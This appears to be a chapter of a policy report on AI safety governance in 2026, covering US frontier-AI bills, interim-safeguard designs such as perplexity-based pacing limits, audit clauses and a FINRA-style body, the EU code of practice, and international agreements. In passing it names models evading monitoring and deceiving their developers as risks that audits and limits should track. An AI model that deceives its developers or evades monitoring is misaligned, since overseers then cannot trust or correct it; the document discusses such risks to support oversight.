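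In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) counted several new safety bills in the months that followed. The vote showed that nearly all senators were unwilling to give up state laws for nothing, but they have yet to agree on what they would accept in exchange.

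### Which body should be in charge

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Department of Energy to test AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give that job to the Department of Homeland Security. Roll Call reported that their bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

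| Proposal | Body in charge | Main powers | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | License auditors and evaluate models; fines of up to $1 million a day | Draft in June 2026; the FRONTIER Act took over its rules for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary of commerce | Write rules, license auditors; the commerce secretary could suspend a model | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |
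| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Test models before release | Sponsors were asking for a vote in September 2026 |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | Order a model to shut down | No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |

The Energy and Commerce Departments each have a plausible claim. The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories and knows how to run classified tests. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because the public can see what it does, while a security agency would keep the work out of sight.

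The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is a reason to worry about Trahan's choice of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary and decide whether to suspend a model. An official who spends most of the week helping American companies sell AI abroad might be slow to suspend one of their models. An independent commission would reduce this conflict of interest, but the White House asked Congress not to create new rulemaking bodies of this kind.

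### Ten weeks in the Senate

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced his own bill on compulsory testing on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In his prepared speech, he said that national security failures often come when officials see a threat "but fail to act until after a crisis", according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

The crisis seemed to help at first. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people involved saw a bill by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A draft from Senate negotiators, apparently of the same bill, would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models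 and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and Trahan and Beyer led a similar appeal to House leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

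Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he couldn't see a solution reaching a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation had barely come up at their party's weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

Nineteen days after Gold's report, the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying he was frustrated by the lack of bipartisan agreement. Any committee vote would have to wait until the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

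That same day, 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, which would create an AI Safety Board. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump and the company leaders signed their accord at the White House the same day.

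Cruz's objection is weak evidence of the Senate's views. A single senator can block a request for unanimous consent, so few serious regulatory bills could pass that way, and Cruz was negotiating a bill of his own. Senators sometimes use the procedure mainly to make an opponent object in public. The failure of the Cruz–Klobuchar talks is more informative, because the negotiators included the committee chairman and the majority leader, who could have brought a bill to a vote.

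### A commission or a citizens' assembly

Some people have proposed ways of producing agreement instead of waiting for it. Zoë Baird, who advised Biden's commerce secretary on technology, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), she would give it six months to produce a first report, so that a new Congress could act in the spring. It would answer four questions:

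- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it need?
- What should developers and the businesses that use their models be responsible for, and how should the law enforce this?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird doesn't want Congress to wait for the answers before doing anything. She would require independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews immediately.

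Her precedents only partly support her. After the Cold War, a congressional commission recommended that American intelligence agencies pay more attention to new threats such as terrorism. She rightly presents this as foresight, but the agencies still failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001. The later 9/11 Commission had far more influence. Congress passed a major intelligence reform in December 2004, five months after the commission's final report. The commission gave legislators a shared plan, but the pressure to adopt it came from voters' fresh memories of the attacks and hard lobbying by the victims' families.

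Congress has already tried one commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021 and produced a very long report, mainly about competing with China. Congress adopted a number of its recommendations but still had no statute on frontier AI five years later. A new commission could easily give legislators an excuse to postpone a vote, unless Congress promised in advance to vote on the commission's recommendations.

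Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. Organisers of such an assembly choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question in small groups over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a group with varied perspectives can often make better decisions than a smaller group with more expertise but similar perspectives.

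An assembly could show what people would want after learning about the trade-offs, which polls can't do. Its members have no campaign donors and don't need to win an election. This could help with preemption, where legislators are defending positions they have already taken in public. An assembly would help less with technical questions, such as how an auditor should test a model for deception, and the organisers' choice of experts could influence the result.

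Past citizens' assemblies have had mixed success getting their recommendations adopted. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004. Almost 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and weakened others.

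Baird's commission would include some of the people who can block a bill, which makes a deal more likely but tends to exclude ideas they dislike. Landemore's assembly would be more independent but have no power over those people. Neither body could stop a senator from objecting to a bill or a president from vetoing it.

### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed expires then. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and competing bills. Democrats will then control Congress, so their leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. Mike Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI safety bills off the House floor, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wants strong federal standards with independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal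 standard.

Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. He may be less likely to sign the law most of them want, which has strict federal duties and no preemption. If they accept preemption to win his signature, they could lose the support of Cantwell and many of the groups that have campaigned for a law.

A smaller bill could avoid much of this argument. Congress could establish CAISI in law, fund it for several years and require developers to report serious incidents to it, without overriding state law. The administration already tests models through CAISI, so it would have less reason to object to this than to a new regulator. Companies would gain little, because they would still have to follow the states' rules. The bill also wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. But it would give the government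 a permanent staff who could collect evidence and advise on stronger rules, and Congress could add powers the next time there is enough political support.

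## Rules designed to turn temporary measures into permanent ones

Legislators who agree on a stopgap often can't agree on what should replace it. Whoever writes an interim safeguard therefore needs to settle in advance what happens if the deadline passes and nobody has acted. Lawyers call that outcome the default. Four common designs have different defaults:

| Design | What starts the change | Who decides | If nobody acts | How it tends to fail |
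| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | A date | Legislators | The measure ends | A few opponents block the renewal |
| Measured condition | A test result | Whoever does the measuring | The limit stays | Companies improve in ways the test misses |
| Stand-in code | Publication of formal standards | Standards bodies and a regulator | The code stays | The standards never arrive |
| Supervised industry body | A law that puts a regulator over the body | The body, subject to the regulator | Existing rules stay | The members control the body |

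### Sunset and review clauses

In October 2006 Congress gave the US Department of Homeland Security six months to write interim security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The department's authority would end after three years. The rules were to apply until another law expressly replaced them, but nobody had the job of producing that law.

Plants that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them. The department ranked the plants by risk, the riskiest wrote security plans, and inspectors checked them. Congress didn't pass a replacement within three years, so it kept extending the authority in spending bills, often for a year or less. An internal review in 2011 found that the department had not approved any security plans. Companies complained that it made little sense to invest in meeting rules that might soon disappear.

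Congress passed a fuller law in December 2014, but it too had a four-year limit, and more extensions followed. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme. Senator Rand Paul objected when colleagues tried to pass the renewal by unanimous consent, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Inspectors lost the power to enter about 3,200 high-risk plants, and the department could no longer check workers there against the terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored the programme.

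Almost nobody in Congress had wanted this result. But a sunset clause removes the protection that the Senate's 60-vote rule gives a permanent law. Opponents can end the measure by blocking its renewal, which takes 41 senators, or possibly just one when time is short.

Sunset clauses work better when a lapse would hurt the people who could block renewal. Canada's Bank Act forbids banks to do business after a set date unless Parliament extends that date, which normally means a full review about every five years. Parliament has always acted in time, since neither the banks nor their customers could tolerate a lapse. A frontier developer would usually be glad to see a safety rule expire. Congress could change that by making something the companies want expire on the same day as the rule. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act came close to this, because its bar on state regulation of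 AI development would have ended after three years.

A review clause is milder because it requires someone to reconsider a measure by a certain date but leaves the measure in force meanwhile. For example, California's legislature receives yearly advice on its definition of a frontier model. When review clauses fail, it is usually because legislators ignore the review that officials deliver.

Congress used a stronger kind of review to close military bases, which most members supported only outside their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. If the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. Members who would never have voted to close a local base could therefore let it close by not acting. Congress didn't block any of the four lists produced under the law.

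### Limits that depend on a measurement

A date is a poor guide to when a fast-moving technology becomes dangerous or when researchers learn to control it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed tying limits on AI development to measurements instead. His plan has roughly four steps:

1. Developers agree on a way to measure progress that works across companies.
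2. They set a first limit and commit not to cross it.
3. They agree on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's automated checks of a model's written reasoning.
4. When researchers reach the milestone, developers may continue to the next limit.

The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The average loss over a large sample of text is the log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions.

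Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. He didn't name a first limit or define the milestone precisely.

OpenAI also published its pretraining results back to GPT-3.5, which few companies would willingly show their competitors. Sam Altman called the article the most important thing the company had published in a while and linked it to the White House accord, in which the companies had agreed to develop common standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural thing to track, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*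 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Critics quickly found problems with the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.70 and about 0.54, so the second would appear much closer to a limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference.

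A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing working code and so on. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve in reply and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

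- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal score of overall ability puts them at 127 and 142.5.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- If the limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

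A loss limit could even stop a less capable model before a more capable one. GPT-4.5 scored 137 to o3's 149, but it has a lower loss, so it would have reached the limit first. These scores come from a competitor, but OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz noticed that they show little pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though the later model was far more capable.

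Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing any one limit stopped development, a company couldn't avoid the limits by moving its effort from one kind of training to another. However, there would be more false alarms and more measurements to argue about.

Pachocki's plan gives no one the job of deciding whether researchers have reached the milestone. Kaplan describes the limits as something companies would adopt individually, so each could end up judging for itself, with billions of dollars at stake. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal published by the research group GovAI, handles this better in some versions. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses the related work, other developers are told and pause theirs, and they resume only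 after meeting safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds them to this. In a stronger one, a single auditor tests every participating company's models.

The plan's default is cautious for companies that sign up, because the limit stays in place until monitoring improves. Until they sign up, companies can continue as before. By October, Altman had presented employees with three proposals for a common pace, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find agreement very difficult. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also risk breaking antitrust law unless a government approves the arrangement.

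A limit on finished models also doesn't stop research. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies waiting at the limit would keep finding better training methods, so their models could improve very suddenly once the limit was lifted. He preferred limits on computing. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log how they use their chips and move some from research to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of computing to 20%. They concede that a company could cheat their basic accounting method, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

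### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by setting the duties in law first and letting a temporary code fill in the details. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

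The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do these things. European standards bodies are supposed to write formal technical standards, and a company that follows a standard accepted by the European Commission will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until those standards are ready, a company can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

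The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was finished by 2 August. That gave companies a reason to cooperate, because they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules. The Commission judged the code adequate on 1 August, a day before the duties began.

About two dozen companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer was among them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them, so refusing to sign helps a company much less than refusing a purely voluntary promise would.

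For the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

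The weakness of this design is that the successor may never arrive. The standards bodies have been slow even with standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules for many of those uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

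If a standard is late, the Commission's proposal for high-risk uses would leave the public without protection until it arrives. For general-purpose models, the law and the code stay in force during a delay, so the worst likely result is that a temporary code becomes permanent and grows out of date. An interim safeguard is therefore safer when it fills in the details of an existing law than when it substitutes for a law that has not yet been made.

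### An industry body under a public regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He wrote that testing needed to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models.

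FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, but a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stands behind it. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join.
2. FINRA drafts rules and files them with the SEC, which usually invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
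3. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them.
4. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Members pay for nearly all of this through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading, so FINRA doesn't need money from Congress. Its board must have more public members than industry members. If FINRA neglects a problem, the SEC can still act against the firm or FINRA itself.

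This system took almost fifty years to build. Congress created the SEC in 1934, let brokers form supervised associations in 1938, and didn't require nearly all brokers to join one until 1983. The regulator existed before the associations, and the AI companies are attempting the reverse order. OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

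Even a supervised body can fail. Bernard Madoff, who had helped govern FINRA's predecessor, ran an enormous fraud for years from a firm that it inspected. FINRA said it had no authority to examine the investment business where the fraud took place, but the SEC did have authority and also missed the fraud. Courts may also limit how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could stop a release might need a similar government review, which would have to be quick.

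FINRA's funding model would be hard to copy in AI because there are so few frontier developers. No single brokerage firm can leave FINRA short of money by withholding its fees, but an AI body might have six large members, each paying a sixth of the budget, and could lose that share if one refused to pay. A law would need to set the fees and make them compulsory.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to the people who need to know, and a duty to fix what testers find. No federal regulator can now impose that duty on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would create a regulator that could. Without one, the companies' body would look more like Responsible Care in its early years than like FINRA.

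### Adding an audit clause to the accord

The outside audits promised in the White House accord could become permanent, but the accord has no date for the first one and names no agency to receive the results. Suppose that in January 2027 the companies added four provisions. The dates are only examples:

1. Deadline: each company completes its first outside audit by 30 September 2027 and another every year after that.
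2. Responsible agency: CAISI, the federal testing office, keeps a list of qualified auditors, assigns one to each company and receives the full report. If CAISI doesn't make an assignment within 60 days, the company must hire an auditor that meets Illinois's independence rules.
3. Default: each company immediately adds the audit promise to the safety framework it publishes under California law. It takes effect there on 1 January 2028 unless Congress has already required yearly outside audits.
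4. Review: CAISI reconsiders what the audits cover by 30 June 2028 and every year after that. Audits continue if a review is late.

The default needs no vote in Congress. California could fine a company that skipped its audit in 2028, because the company would have promised the audit in its published framework. Illinois's audits start on the same day but are narrower, because the accord's auditor would also check whether the controls work.

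The obvious threat to such a clause is capture, in which the companies gain control over the people who are supposed to check them. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to report favorably. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with 473 plants. In about half of the plants, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

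This is strong evidence for letting CAISI assign the auditors and for adding a central fund and repeat checks, which the four provisions lack. But measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developer. There are also few qualified AI auditors, and many have worked for the developers or hope to. CAISI also needs developers' cooperation for its other tests. Publishing a summary of each audit would help, because other researchers could notice an auditor who never finds anything wrong.

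The clause works fairly well against deadlock. If Congress does nothing, the promise becomes enforceable in California. If the White House tells CAISI not to take part, the audits still go ahead, although the company chooses its auditor. A weak federal law without audits wouldn't satisfy the condition in the third provision. But if that law also overrode California's rules, the promise would again be voluntary, and nothing the companies wrote in the accord could prevent that.

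Under California's law, a company could also remove its audit promise, as long as it is open about weakening its framework. Congress could close this gap with a short statute that makes the audits compulsory on a set date unless Congress passes something better first. The base-closure law shows that members will sometimes accept a default they would not vote for directly, but they would still have to pass the statute that creates it.

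The threshold in any rule that relies on a number can become obsolete. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that many governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's figures suggest that this described the company well until late 2025. Then pretraining began to improve quickly again, starting with GPT-5.3. A rule aimed only at pretraining, or only at the other methods, would have missed much of the progress at some point.

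The audit clause has no threshold of its own, because the auditor examines a company's controls on all its frontier models, including unreleased ones, but it inherits California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and escape the law.

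Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard for AI to need revision within a year or two. If the trend the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 continued, the length of hacking tasks that models can finish would grow about sixfold in one year and 34-fold in two, so a yearly review is much safer than one every two years. CAISI could change the tests without waiting for legislators, the kind of flexibility Winter and Bullock recommend, but only California can change the definition in its law.

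The reviews would also need people who can do the technical work. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules described preemption in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would assess them. Putting a date in the accord wouldn't settle those questions. A new company with a dangerous model would also have no duty under the clause if it had never signed the accord.

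## Temporary arrangements between states

California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Nobody has that kind of authority over national governments, so they have to hold one another to their agreements. This makes lasting institutions harder to build between countries than within them.

One difficulty is that treaties depend on each government's consent. A government that dislikes a treaty can stay out, sign and never ratify, or leave later, whereas legislators who lose a vote still have to obey the law. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

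Governments also need to know whether the others are keeping their commitments. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but a data centre used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference, though they might also learn commercial or military secrets.

Finally, a government may reject an agreement that would make it safer because it fears that a rival would gain more. The two-company game from earlier can show how much this matters. There, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, and racing alone 4 (with 1 for the rival). Restraint could last if δ, the weight each side gave the next round, was at least 1/2. Now suppose the players are governments, and each adds *w* times its lead over the other to its own payoff. Only a lone racer has a lead, which is 4 − 1 = 3, so racing alone is now worth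 4 + 3*w*. Restraint lasts if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 3*w* + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (1 + 3*w*)/(2 + 3*w*). If a government cares as much about its lead as about its own gains (*w* = 1), δ must be at least 0.8. If it takes the other side an extra round to notice the cheating, δ must be at least about 0.89.

### Four kinds of agreement

| Kind | What governments agree to | Who checks | Example |
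| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Aims and promises without legal force | Nobody | The Paris Call of November 2026 |
| Network of national bodies | Their agencies share methods and results | Each agency, in its own country | The network of national AI institutes |
| Framework treaty | Binding general duties, with details to follow in later agreements called protocols | Usually a regular meeting of members | The 1985 ozone convention |
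| Organisation with inspection powers | Access for international inspectors | The organisation's staff | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

No international organisation can inspect frontier developers. The Council of Europe adopted a framework treaty on AI in 2024, but the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments exempt their national security work.

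A framework treaty lets governments agree on a process before they agree on limits, but they may never reach the second agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, reports that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas advise listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. Other researchers in the review think that rivalry between the great powers rules out a treaty for now. They recommend declarations and shared norms, which might prepare the way for one.

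### What governments and companies have promised so far

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the 16 companies that promised to publish safety frameworks also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the strongest promise in any of the international arrangements. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and several have since weakened their frameworks.

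Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their AI institutes. The resulting network began work that November with members from nine countries and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no power over companies or governments. China was not a founding member. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no official national institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

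The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise the evidence every year but don't prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Governments discuss AI at a separate Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026). Neither body commits governments to act on a dangerous model. The panel could still help with a later agreement, because governments that accept the same evidence have fewer disagreements to settle.

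### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

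The declaration is still open to new signatories. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta, which had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier, didn't sign either. No Chinese developer was on the early lists of signatories.

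The companies' firmest promise is to have ways of shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Their promise to support outside testing is much looser because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds little in a country without binding national standards, such as the United States. Governments agreed to give whistleblowers safe channels. They agreed only to improve existing arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents and to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

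The French safety group CeSIA rightly complained that the declaration has little force. It contains no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. The signatories may not have agreed on the wording at first, since the version Canada published leaves verification out of the list of urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it.

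### The proposal for a global framework

In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would be a proper trigger for action, which most arrangements for frontier AI lack, but the leaders didn't suggest any thresholds.

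On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that need it. He wanted governments to finish it within a year and put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

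Guterres gave governments a deadline but can't make them negotiate. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to press them.

Smaller countries may have more influence as customers. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the summit that a government buying AI should require, as a condition of the sale, the ability to cut off its access to the model in an emergency. Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to enter a market. Barbados couldn't impose such a condition alone, but a developer would find it costly to give up the whole European market.

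### The United States and China

President Trump rejected global AI regulation at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, while President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). In July 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

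Trump is more willing to deal with China directly. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures (RIA Novosti, *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ*, 2026). Bessent said both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These accounts do not specify what either country would have to do differently.

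The dispute over chips shows the fear of a rival's gain. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The leaders left the dispute over export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Chinese officials can read American safety proposals as another way to hold China back. American officials can reply that a limit on the most capable models would bind American companies first, because they are ahead.

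### A treaty that tightens when tests show danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" AI safety treaty, which would let development continue unless auditors found that it had become too dangerous. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on a threshold, measured by the computing used in training. Smaller models stay outside the treaty.
2. Above the threshold, auditors examine the model, the developer's security and how the company manages risk.
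3. National AI institutes oversee the audits as an international network.
4. If the institutes judge the risks unacceptable, they can pause development.

Under the treaty, crossing the threshold triggers audits, and a failed audit triggers a pause. A government that doubts the danger gives up fairly little by joining, because it expects its companies to pass. The treaty also builds on existing institutes.

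Those institutes would need much more power than they have now, since neither the British nor the American one can order a company to stop. China would also have to join the network. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the most revealing tests need access to a model's weights, and a government may give that access only to its own institute. Chinese officials would then have to trust an American finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa. Britain and the United States could probably accept each other's results, but the treaty is most needed between countries that don't trust each other.

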